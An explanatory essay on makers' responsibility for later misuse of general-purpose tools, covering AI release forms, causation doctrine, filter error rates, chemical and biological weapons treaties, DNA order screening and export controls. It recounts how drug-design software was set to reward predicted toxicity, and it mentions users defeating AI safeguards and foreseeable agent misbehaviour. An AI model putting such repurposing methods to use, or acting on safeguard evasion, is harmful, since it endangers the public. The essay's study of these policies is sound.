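# Responsibility for general-purpose tools whose harmful uses are chosen later

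## What is fixed when a tool is built and what arrives when it is used

A general component is a tool, library, model or service that one party builds for many uses and another party uses for a particular purpose. Most software fits this definition, as do many chemicals, machine parts and household devices. What does the maker owe to people harmed by a later user, if the maker did not choose the victims and perhaps could not have known who they would be? Legislators and courts have answered differently for chemical precursors, video recorders and AI models, but their answers draw on shared ideas about control, knowledge and causation. A very small program is enough to introduce these ideas.

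A function of a few lines accepts a message and a list of addresses and sends the message to every address. A school secretary runs it with the spring newsletter and the addresses of 400 parents. A fraudster runs it with a notice about an unpaid parcel fee and 400 addresses from a stolen database. The code is identical in both runs, so nobody could tell the newsletter from the fraud by inspecting it. The runs differ only in their inputs. Users supply these, including any target, at call time, which is when they run the component.

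The choices made before a tool is used are not all neutral. When the maker builds a function that sends messages, she decides whether it can send ten a minute or ten thousand, whether the caller can forge the sender's name, and whether it keeps a log. At this stage she knows the code thoroughly but knows its users only as a group. At release she decides who can get the function, on what terms and under what description. If she advertises bulk mail that spam filters will miss, she tells buyers something about the use she expects. When the function is called, the user chooses the message and the list, and knows their purpose. How much the maker knows by then depends mostly on whose computer is running the code. Recipients are often the first to recognise a fraud, so a working complaints address can matter as much as a log.

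### Four forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a similar scale. Four forms of release are enough to discuss most questions of responsibility.

| Form of release | What the maker sees at call time | What the maker can refuse | What the maker can withdraw |
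|---|---|---|---|
| Source library: code that others copy into their own programs | Nothing, unless users report back | Nothing after download | Future versions only |
| Open weights: a model's trained parameters, free to download | Nothing, unless users report back | Nothing after download | Future versions only |
| Hosted model: a model on the provider's computers | Requests and replies | A single request or a whole account | The model, for everyone |
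| Hosted agent: a hosted model that also operates tools | Requests, replies and the steps the agent takes | A single step in the middle of a task | The agent and its permissions, but not messages it has already sent |

The author of a library may be many layers away from anyone who suffers harm. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites a count of more than 130 libraries that Caffe, a framework for building AI models, depends on, and 97 Python modules for the better-known TensorFlow. People can download and use such components without notifying the developer, which makes it hard to warn them about faults found later.

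The host of an AI model can monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer who releases a model's weights loses all of these controls over downloaded copies. Licence terms do not restore them, because restrictions on downstream use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A host can also roll out a fix to everybody, whereas *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a fix to open weights reaches only the developers who choose to adopt it. That framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases open models itself and so has an interest in openness.

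Unlike a small software library, model weights can be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum hardware for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally at eight Nvidia H100 processors, about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, though renting takes less money up front. By contrast, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. A maker's estimate of likely misuse ought therefore to account for both who can download a model and who can run it.

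Hosting gives the maker far more control, but Tse and colleagues note that even closed providers have a narrow view of what their customers do. A provider that receives a request for a polite notice about an unpaid parcel fee can read the whole request and still not know whether the customer is a courier. If the customer is an app with thousands of users, the provider may see only the app.

A provider has better evidence when it hosts an agent, because it can watch the agent open the stolen database and start sending messages. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists principles for agents that include least privilege (granting only the permissions a task needs), auditability, interruptibility and human oversight, and a host is well placed to apply all four. Agents also make call time harder to define, because a user may supply only a goal, such as finding people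 likely to respond to an offer. The agent then compiles the list of targets during the run, without any person having entered them.

### Intent, knowledge and foreseeability

Whether a maker answers for a user's harm usually depends on what the maker had in mind, or should have had in mind. A person intends a harm when bringing it about is the aim. The author of the mailing function intends fraud if she writes it so that a friend can run the parcel scheme. She has actual knowledge if she has no such aim but is aware of the scheme, perhaps because a customer's email explains what the list is for. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because the signs were there to see. A provider that leaves 300 complaints about one account unread may find that a court treats it as having read them. (US export rules have their own definition, under which awareness of a high probability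 counts as knowledge.)

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the maker's position would have anticipated it, even without knowing who the particular user or victim would be. Foreseeability is different from probability. An opinion in the Washington Supreme Court case *McKown v. Simon Property Group, Inc* quotes the court's 1991 ruling in *Ayers v. Johnson & Johnson*: "harm might be likely but unforeseeable, or foreseeable but unlikely." Fraud by bulk message is foreseeable but unlikely, because anyone in the business expects some of it but almost no individual call is fraudulent.

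Almost every maker of a popular tool knows that some users do harm with it, but that is very different from knowing that a particular customer will defraud particular people. Much of the disagreement between courts and regulators is about how specific the knowledge has to be. The timing of the knowledge also matters. A programmer who publishes a software library acts when she releases it. A complaint a year later cannot change what she knew then, though it bears on whether she should publish the next version. A host acts again with every call it serves, and each complaint it reads changes what it knows when it serves the next one.

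Rules that depend on what a developer knew can give developers a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of tort liability (liability to compensate people for civil wrongs) to discourage frontier AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Constructive knowledge, which treats developers as knowing what they should have known, partly solves this problem because it removes the benefit of ignoring obvious signs. It does little about risks that only an expensive search would reveal.

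### The intervening act

Suppose a victim of the parcel fraud sues the author of the function. She may be able to show cause in fact, meaning that the message would not have reached her without the function. She must also establish legal or "proximate" cause, against which the author can raise an old defence, *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act).

The legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the defence its standard formula, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes and then criticises. A later person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the earlier actor of criminal responsibility, if the later person means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting in concert. The reasoning is that an act governed by one person's will is that person's doing and cannot also be someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation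 in the Law* lists the conditions that Anglo-American courts look for, all of which the parcel fraudster meets: the later actor must act voluntarily, without coercion, with serious fault, as a responsible agent, and for motives that the defendant did not supply.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the doctrine strictly in a drugs case. *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) reports that the defendant, Kennedy, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. According to WLR Daily's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a supplier in that position is "never" guilty of manslaughter if the person who died was a fully informed and responsible adult. This is a strong precedent for makers, since Kennedy was much closer to the harm than someone who writes a library. But the man who died chose to take the risk, unlike people who receive a fraudulent message.

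*Novus Actus and Beyond* questions whether the formula explains what courts do. An addict taking a dose is a poor example of free action. In another English case, *Blaue*, a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion after considering it on religious grounds, and the court still held her attacker responsible for her death. The article favours the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, in which expectable behaviour, even when voluntary, does less to break the causal connection. Feinberg also considered how strongly the earlier actor prompted the later act. When a slight and commonplace stimulus is enough, the later actor's own character explains most of the act, and the act is mostly theirs.

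For general tools, these two considerations support opposite conclusions. The mailing function does little to prompt fraud, since it gives nobody a motive to commit it. But over a million calls, some fraud is about as predictable as anything people do. If the maker intended the harm, that can settle the matter against them, because courts seldom accept that a consequence was too remote when the defendant was trying to produce it.

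Foreseeability weakens the defence more in negligence law, where the claimant may be complaining precisely that the defendant failed to guard against other people. Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020) reproduces text from an influential summary of US common law, under which an act can be negligent because it creates an unreasonable risk through a third person's foreseeable action. In a New York case, a contractor had left a roadside excavation badly protected, and a driver who had not taken his medication had a seizure and drove into it. The court let the claim against the contractor stand. According to LexPlug's *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp*, the court reasoned that the contractor was careless precisely because a car might enter the site, so a car doing so could not break the chain of causation.

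But the driver in that case was careless, while the fraudster acts on purpose. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* shows why this matters. In its example, someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to go along a canal. The obstructer is responsible if the walker falls in, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by. Whether falling in and being thrown in belong to the same risk depends on how one describes the risk, and lawyers for makers and for victims will describe it differently.

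*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue that a user who defeats a model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a malicious prompt can break it, but would still allow a contributory claim against a developer who carelessly made the tool easy to exploit. With AI agents, the harmful choice may come from the software itself. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which drafts statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. On that premise, an agent's choice cannot be the free act of another person. Misbehaviour by agents may be foreseeable in general even when no one could predict the particular instance. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that this helps establish a duty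 of care, but objects that it does not tell a court how to divide the fault between developer and user.

Foreseeable harm can support a negligence claim but is not enough to establish liability. An analysis in Lawfare explains that AI developers already owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. They are liable, however, only if they were careless and the carelessness caused the harm. Some scholars would remove the requirement of fault and make liability strict, a proposal debated most actively for agents.

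### Moral complicity and legal liability

A maker who is not liable for causing a harm may still be liable as an accomplice. Hart and Honoré hold that the law needs separate rules for accomplices because, when a wrongdoer acts freely, those who helped did not cause the crime. *Novus Actus and Beyond* disputes this, arguing that help can also be a cause, but agrees that accomplices fall under a separate set of rules. These rules apply to people who aid, abet, counsel or procure a crime. They are part of secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed.

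Moral complicity is a looser notion. It means sharing in another person's wrong by helping with it or making it easier, with some awareness of doing so. Suppose the programmer who wrote the mailing function learns that one firm uses it only for fraud, but keeps answering the firm's technical questions because the bugs are interesting. Many people would call her complicit whether or not a prosecutor could prove an offence. Legal liability can also exist without moral fault, as when an employer has to pay for a wrong that an employee committed. A maker who broke no law may therefore still be morally at fault, and moral discomfort about a tool is not enough to establish a legal claim.

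### What a duty to check every call would involve

A host can check every call, but that does not necessarily mean it must. In an invented but plausible example of such checking, a provider serves 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Harmful calls stopped: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Harmful calls missed: 100 − 90 = 10
- Innocent calls flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
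- Share of flags that are right: 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The filter is quite good, but more than 99 in every 100 of its flags are mistakes because harmful calls are so rare. Innocent calls outnumber them by almost ten thousand to one, so a small error rate among innocent calls produces far more flags than the harmful calls do. Catching all 100 harmful calls would still leave the share of correct flags under 1%. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.1% of innocent calls, would raise that share to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about one innocent call in 11,000.

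The filter is still useful, because a flagged call is about 89 times as likely to be harmful as a call picked at random. Whether the provider should act on a flag depends on how much the action harms innocent users. A common but contested approach to negligence compares the probability and size of a harm with the burden of preventing it. Here the provider stops 111 innocent calls for every harmful one, so stopping flagged calls does more good than harm if the average harm prevented is more than 111 times the average harm done by a wrongful stop, leaving aside the cost of running the filter. Preventing a serious fraud easily meets that condition if a stop means the school secretary has to confirm who she is, but it may not if the provider closes her account or gives her name to the police. Sending every flag to a human reviewer reduces the mistakes, but at three minutes each the 10,089 flags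 take about 504 hours, and staff have to read thousands of innocent people's messages.

The figures also affect what a provider can be said to know. A single flag that is right less than one time in a hundred hardly amounts to knowing that a call is harmful, and the ten harmful calls that the filter misses do not prove carelessness. The provider has stronger evidence of harmful use when one account draws twenty flags in a week, or when a reviewer has read and confirmed a flag. A host can therefore meet a duty to run a reasonable filter and follow up on its flags, but not a duty to let no harmful call through. The developer of a library or a set of open weights can meet neither duty at call time. She can build a filter into the release, but users can remove it.

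## Chemical and biological dual use: banning purposes and screening orders

Chlorine is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate uses and seriously harmful ones. It disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Banning it would do far more harm than good, and banning a mailing function to stop fraud would have much the same problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids this problem by making a chemical's intended purpose part of the definition of a weapon.

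### Purpose, type and quantity

Article II of the convention, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making one. All of these are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only if their types and quantities fit the permitted purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine.

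Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 40 tonnes of chlorine held by a waterworks to treat water is not a chemical weapon, but a single cylinder is one if its owner keeps it to release in a crowd. The Convention also requires the types and quantities of chemicals held to be consistent with a permitted purpose, which helps when purpose is hard to prove. If a pesticide firm holds ten times as much of a precursor as its plant could ever process, inspectors can measure the excess, and the stock fails the test whatever the directors say about it.

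The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments declare and where inspectors look. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Chlorine is on none of them. It is still a chemical weapon when someone deliberately releases it to harm people, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a disarmament researcher's commentary on the suspected chlorine attack at Douma, Syria, in 2018.

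A list gives manufacturers certainty, but it can include only the chemicals its drafters know about and think of. The purpose test also covers substances that nobody had invented when the treaty was written, which is one reason the negotiators chose it. Member states added the nerve agents known as Novichoks to the schedules only in 2019, a year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury, but under the purpose test a Novichok made for use as a poison was already a chemical weapon.

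The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has similar wording but no schedules. Its Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Its emphasis on whether the holder can justify having the material differs slightly from the chemical treaty's emphasis on what the holder intends. In practice, a government needs much the same evidence to prove a violation of either treaty.

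Both treaties are much less useful when applied to a toolmaker. A company that sells reaction vessels to 500 chemical plants has no purpose for them beyond selling them, so examining its purposes yields nothing. The chemical treaty covers some equipment, but only if it is "specifically designed" for use directly with chemical munitions, which a general-purpose vessel is not. But the treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes equipment "designed, constructed or used" to make the most dangerous chemicals above a certain scale. An ordinary vessel can therefore legally become part of a weapons plant because of how its owner uses it, without any change in what its manufacturer did or knew.

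The manufacturer is not beyond the law. Article I of the chemical treaty forbids member states to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what it bans, and they must extend its prohibitions to people and companies through their criminal law. Someone who supplies a vessel knowing that it is for nerve agent may well be guilty of helping. But that depends on the supplier's knowledge, and the definition of a weapon contains no rule about how much a supplier ought to find out. (Export licensing by end use, the subject of the next section, supplies one.)

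### A drug-design program run in reverse

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons held a conference on new technologies. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, prepared a contribution for it on how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the outcome in 2022 in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

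The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules that might work as medicines, and it normally penalises those that a model predicts to be toxic. The team set it to reward predicted toxicity instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many apparently new compounds. Fabio Urbina told the magazine that the work was no different from what the company had done before. The toxicity model was there to make medicines safer, and it became dangerous only because the people running the program used it for a different purpose.

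The experiment did not show that 40,000 toxic molecules could be made. Urbina and colleagues did not synthesise any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. A model predicted their toxicity, and nobody tested those predictions on the new compounds. The team decided to stop there, and described the human "don't-go-there" voice as important to how the exercise ended.

Some experts who commented in Scientific American found the result inconclusive. Von Csefalvay replied in more detail in *A different shade of grey*. He agreed that the tools of computational pharmacology have long been open to misuse, but thought it very unlikely that an AI-generated agent would ever become more than a theoretical threat. Models of this kind give only a narrow view of what a molecule will do, and none can reliably predict whether making it is feasible or affordable. He added that designing a weapon involves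 further obstacles.

The critics are more convincing about the immediate danger. People who want a nerve agent already know of several, so a longer list of candidates does not remove their main difficulties, which are making and using one. The team's case is stronger on responsibility. It described commercial chemical synthesis as poorly regulated, so a design tool's maker could not rely on someone later in the chain to notice a dangerous request. The general purpose criterion does not help much here either. The team wanted to warn people about misuse and made no chemicals, so its run was allowed under the treaty, but someone who made the same run as a first step towards manufacture would be starting to develop a weapon. A treaty inspector with only the software and its output could not tell the two cases apart.

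Since 2022, concern has spread from small molecules to biology. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government warned that AI could help malicious actors synthesise harmful pathogens (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Researchers now use AI to design proteins. To produce one, a laboratory usually starts by ordering DNA that encodes it, so the company supplying the DNA sees the design before anything physical has been made.

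### Screening DNA orders

A DNA synthesis company offers a general service. A customer sends a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the corresponding molecule and ships it. The order is equivalent to a call to a hosted model. The company is better placed to detect misuse than the host of a mailing function, because the danger lies in the sequence itself, while a fraudulent message can look exactly like a courier's. The company also has time to ask a person about a doubtful order before shipping it.

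A DNA synthesis company can screen an order in two ways. Sequence screening compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. A company needs both because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus. The sequence check identifies a hazard, much as a schedule of chemicals does, and the customer check provides evidence of purpose.

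US rules on screening orders began as advice. Guidance from the US health department (HHS, 2023) recommended baseline standards for the industry. Under the guidance, screening was expected to expand from listed organisms and toxins to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as the science allowed. A framework for federally funded buyers followed in 2024. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers could choose their own screening software under this framework and were to apply standards from NIST, the US standards agency, where available.

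On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The main changes below come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that wants Congress to require screening across the whole market.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
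|---|---|---|
| Evidence that screening works | Suppliers attested to it themselves | NIST verifies screening software and tests both screeners and suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) | Rules on the sale of the machine | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
| Reports of suspicious orders | Suppliers report | Suppliers report, and screeners also report directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |

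The legal duty falls first on the buyer. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government has given suppliers a commercial reason to screen without regulating them directly. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so as of December 2026 most of it is not yet in force.

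The rule on benchtop machines is particularly relevant to software. A machine in a customer's laboratory resembles a downloaded model, and requiring authorisation for every job makes it more like a hosted one. But the manufacturer has to build that requirement in before the sale. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy covers only new machines when many older ones are already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account of *Science* magazine's reporting. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older machines but does not require them to.

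Other scientists in the same account welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder, but he found some of its key terms vague and expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Gronvall thought screening was necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

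A more serious weakness is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simplest to screen them all, but NTI points out that one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. According to the policy, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the checks. This helps explain why major American synthesis companies support a law for the whole market, which would impose the same costs on their competitors. The signatories of an open letter reproduced by HEAL Security, who include the heads of major AI companies as well as critics of AI, also support such a law. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were still before Congress in November 2026.

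The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to take effect. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) considers these initiatives and one in New Zealand. She suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them.

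Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports a test of four screening programs against AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The developers of all four had recently updated them to handle such designs. Two detected the altered sequences robustly without further upgrades and performed better than the 2024 framework required. The other two improved after further upgrades. These results are encouraging, but a supplier must do more than install a program, because a version that was adequate last year may not be adequate now. Horvitz concludes that developers urgently need methods that do more than compare sequences.

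Testing screening software doesn't measure how many suppliers use it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. They want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want buying to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers, for whom a false alarm means a delayed experiment. Finally, they want to prevent malicious buyers from working out from public information which suppliers might let an order through, which is a good reason for testers to publish general findings and tell individual suppliers about their failures privately.

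Makers of protein-design software can help DNA suppliers screen orders. Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, a way of marking AI-generated protein designs without impairing the proteins' function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier could then recognise that a sequence came from an AI tool and look at it more carefully. SynthID Bio is only a proof of concept, and it can help only with designs from tools that apply the mark. But toolmakers can take this precaution at release without knowing anything about future users.

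### Research that others could misuse

A published experiment is also a general-purpose tool, because its author cannot choose who will repeat it or why. "Dual-use research of concern" is the established term for legitimate life-sciences research whose knowledge, products or methods someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. American policies issued from 2012 onwards required researchers and their institutions to identify such work and plan for its risks. On 20 July 2026 the government replaced all of these policies, including the latest, from 2024, with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

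The new policy cuts off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. A project falls into this category if it involves a biological agent, is capable of causing serious harm to society, and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, undermining a vaccine or recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project only has the potential to meet this definition, an agency may fund it after an independent board has reviewed it and advised that it falls outside the definition.

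Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. This has the same advantage as the general purpose criterion, since a researcher cannot escape review merely because a microbe is not on a list. But the policy treats purpose differently from the weapons treaties. A scientist who makes a virus more transmissible to design a vaccine has a peaceful purpose, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. She may still lose her federal funding, because a substantial risk of the outcome is enough. Her purpose still has some bearing on the decision, because a footnote directs reviewers to weigh the possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm.

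The policy also defines foreseeability unusually explicitly. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. A scientist must therefore anticipate what her peers would anticipate, even if it goes beyond what she happens to know. If the work develops unexpectedly and may meet the definition of dangerous research, she must stop and report it within 24 hours.

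Many scientists think the policy will do more harm to open research than to dangerous research. Gronvall believes it is meant to chill all work on infectious diseases, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but he told Reardon that officials could implement this policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says that closing down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather pay for safer facilities and better training. Infectious-disease experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying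 Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) have similar fears.

There is already some evidence of overreach. About 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025, under the executive order that led to the policy, remain suspended, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Roughly half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions show what officials may do with a broad category when they are being cautious, though they came before the new definition and so do not show how reviewers will apply it. They last until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to establish their own review committees.

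Publication is a particular difficulty because the policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible serious harms. A result can therefore be a problem simply because other people could read it. The policy also asks institutions to keep sensitive findings from public release and suggests that journals consider stricter review. In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government replies that it does not intend to impede basic research or publishing, and that the policy replaces several complex and subjective sets of rules with one clear standard while leaving room for essential medicines and vaccines. It is hard to accept that the standard is clear while Lipsitch, who favours strict controls, cannot tell how strict these will be. A single standard may still be easier to follow once reviewers have decided enough cases.

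Critics of such policies also object that they burden scientists who work openly with public money and miss private actors, who may be harder to observe. The U.S. government acknowledges in its policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need legislation, and it leaves privately funded research to a working group. But the policy does reach some research without federal funding, because a university that takes federal life-sciences money must assess all its life-sciences research and report each year any risky work that others pay for. Laboratories with no federal funding are only encouraged to follow the policy and warned that ignoring it may count against them if they apply for money later.

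Wholly private laboratories are still subject to other laws. The policy leaves in place export controls and the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession of listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds the work. Publicly funded scientists must now judge the consequences of their work, while the main biosafety rules for private scientists still depend on a list. A private company studying an unlisted microbe could therefore do experiments for which a university could not get federal money.

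The policy treats software more leniently than laboratory work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. Instead, a White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology. The restrictions apply when a scientist proposes to create or modify a dangerous agent based on a computed design. Someone who publishes a protein-design model therefore has no duty under this policy to find out what its users intend. The first person who has to assess the danger may be an unrelated scientist applying for a grant years later.

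## Catch-all export controls, from machine parts to AI computing

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a company that sells reaction vessels little guidance on how far to investigate its customers. Export law has more detailed rules on this, but the first step is to check the vessel itself. Governments publish lists of goods that need an export licence, specified precisely enough for an engineer to check. The US Commerce Control List includes vessels of between 100 and 20,000 litres if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of a corrosion-resistant material such as glass, titanium or a high-nickel alloy. The list therefore covers a 5,000-litre glass-lined vessel, but not a stainless steel one of the same size or a glass-lined one of 90 litres.

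Buyers for a weapons programme can get around a control list by choosing unlisted equipment. They can order the steel vessel and replace it when it corrodes, or buy several small ones. In the 1980s Iraq equipped its weapons programmes partly with ordinary Western industrial goods, including general-purpose machine tools. The US government responded in 1990 with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended catch-all controls to chemical, biological and missile programmes. These controls require a licence for an item because of its known end use or end user, even if the item is on no control list. They resemble the chemical treaty's purpose test, except that the seller has to consider the end user's purpose.

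### What an American exporter has to know

The American catch-all clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio receives an order from a foreign trading company for twelve stainless steel vessels. The vessels are not on the control list, so she checks Part 744.

She first considers the end use. She needs a licence if she knows, when she exports the vessels, that they will help someone design, make, stockpile or use chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Similar sections cover nuclear weapons, missiles and drones, and others cover military and military-intelligence uses in particular countries. She then considers the end user. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions it regards as a risk, and most sales to them need a licence whatever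 the buyer plans to do with the goods. Part 744 also restricts what Americans may do for certain weapons programmes, so she may need a licence to send an engineer even if she ships nothing.

The regulations define knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A seller who overlooks a warning sign has done neither, so the definition seems narrower than constructive knowledge. But it also treats "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, and official guidance on warning signs, or "red flags", narrows the difference further.

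The guidance lists red flags such as a customer who won't discuss the end use or who refuses routine installation or training, a product that does not suit the buyer's business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The exporter generally has no duty to check what the customer tells her unless there are red flags, in which case she has to inquire. In this example, the trading company says it makes paint, declines installation and gives a residential address. Unless the manufacturer can find an innocent explanation, she should either refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS, usually by applying for a licence.

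She cannot avoid this by telling her sales staff not to ask questions, which BIS calls self-blinding. Its guidance says that a policy of avoiding bad news gives a company no protection and usually makes a violation worse, and that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. This reduces the incentive to stay ignorant that critics fear knowledge-based rules create. It works best when information would arrive in the normal course of business, but a buyer with a convincing website and cover story may raise no flags.

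For that reason BIS can also tell an exporter in writing that it needs a licence for a particular sale, or for all sales of a product to a particular country, because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to a prohibited use. Exporters call these "is informed" letters. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, received one in August 2022 about sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. An exporter that receives a letter needs a licence for the sales it covers, whatever the exporter believes about the buyer. BIS can base a letter on intelligence that the government would not publish. The letter takes effect immediately, but it binds only the company that receives it. Exporters who have received no letter still have to follow the rest of Part 744.

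### The European version

Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821 has a similar catch-all for unlisted goods and software. An exporter needs authorisation if a national authority has told it that an item is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that could carry them. The same rule covers items that are or may be intended for military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods that were exported without authorisation.

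Under the EU regulation, an exporter who is "aware" of one of these uses has to notify the authority, which then decides whether the sale needs authorisation, whereas the American manufacturer has to decide that herself. The regulation does not define awareness to include knowing that such a use is highly probable, although member states may extend the requirement to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. A company could therefore have to report a doubtful order in one member state but not in another.

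Article 5 applies to unlisted cyber-surveillance items. Exporters need authorisation if an authority informs them that the items are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. They must also notify the authority if they learn of such an intended use through their own due diligence. This standard is stricter than the one for vessels because it presupposes that the exporter has made inquiries. But Article 5 covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. A secret police force can search intercepted messages with an ordinary database or a general language model, and Article 5 would not normally apply to the maker of either, even if the maker knew of this use. The American catch-alls have no such design limit, but most of them concern weapons and military uses.

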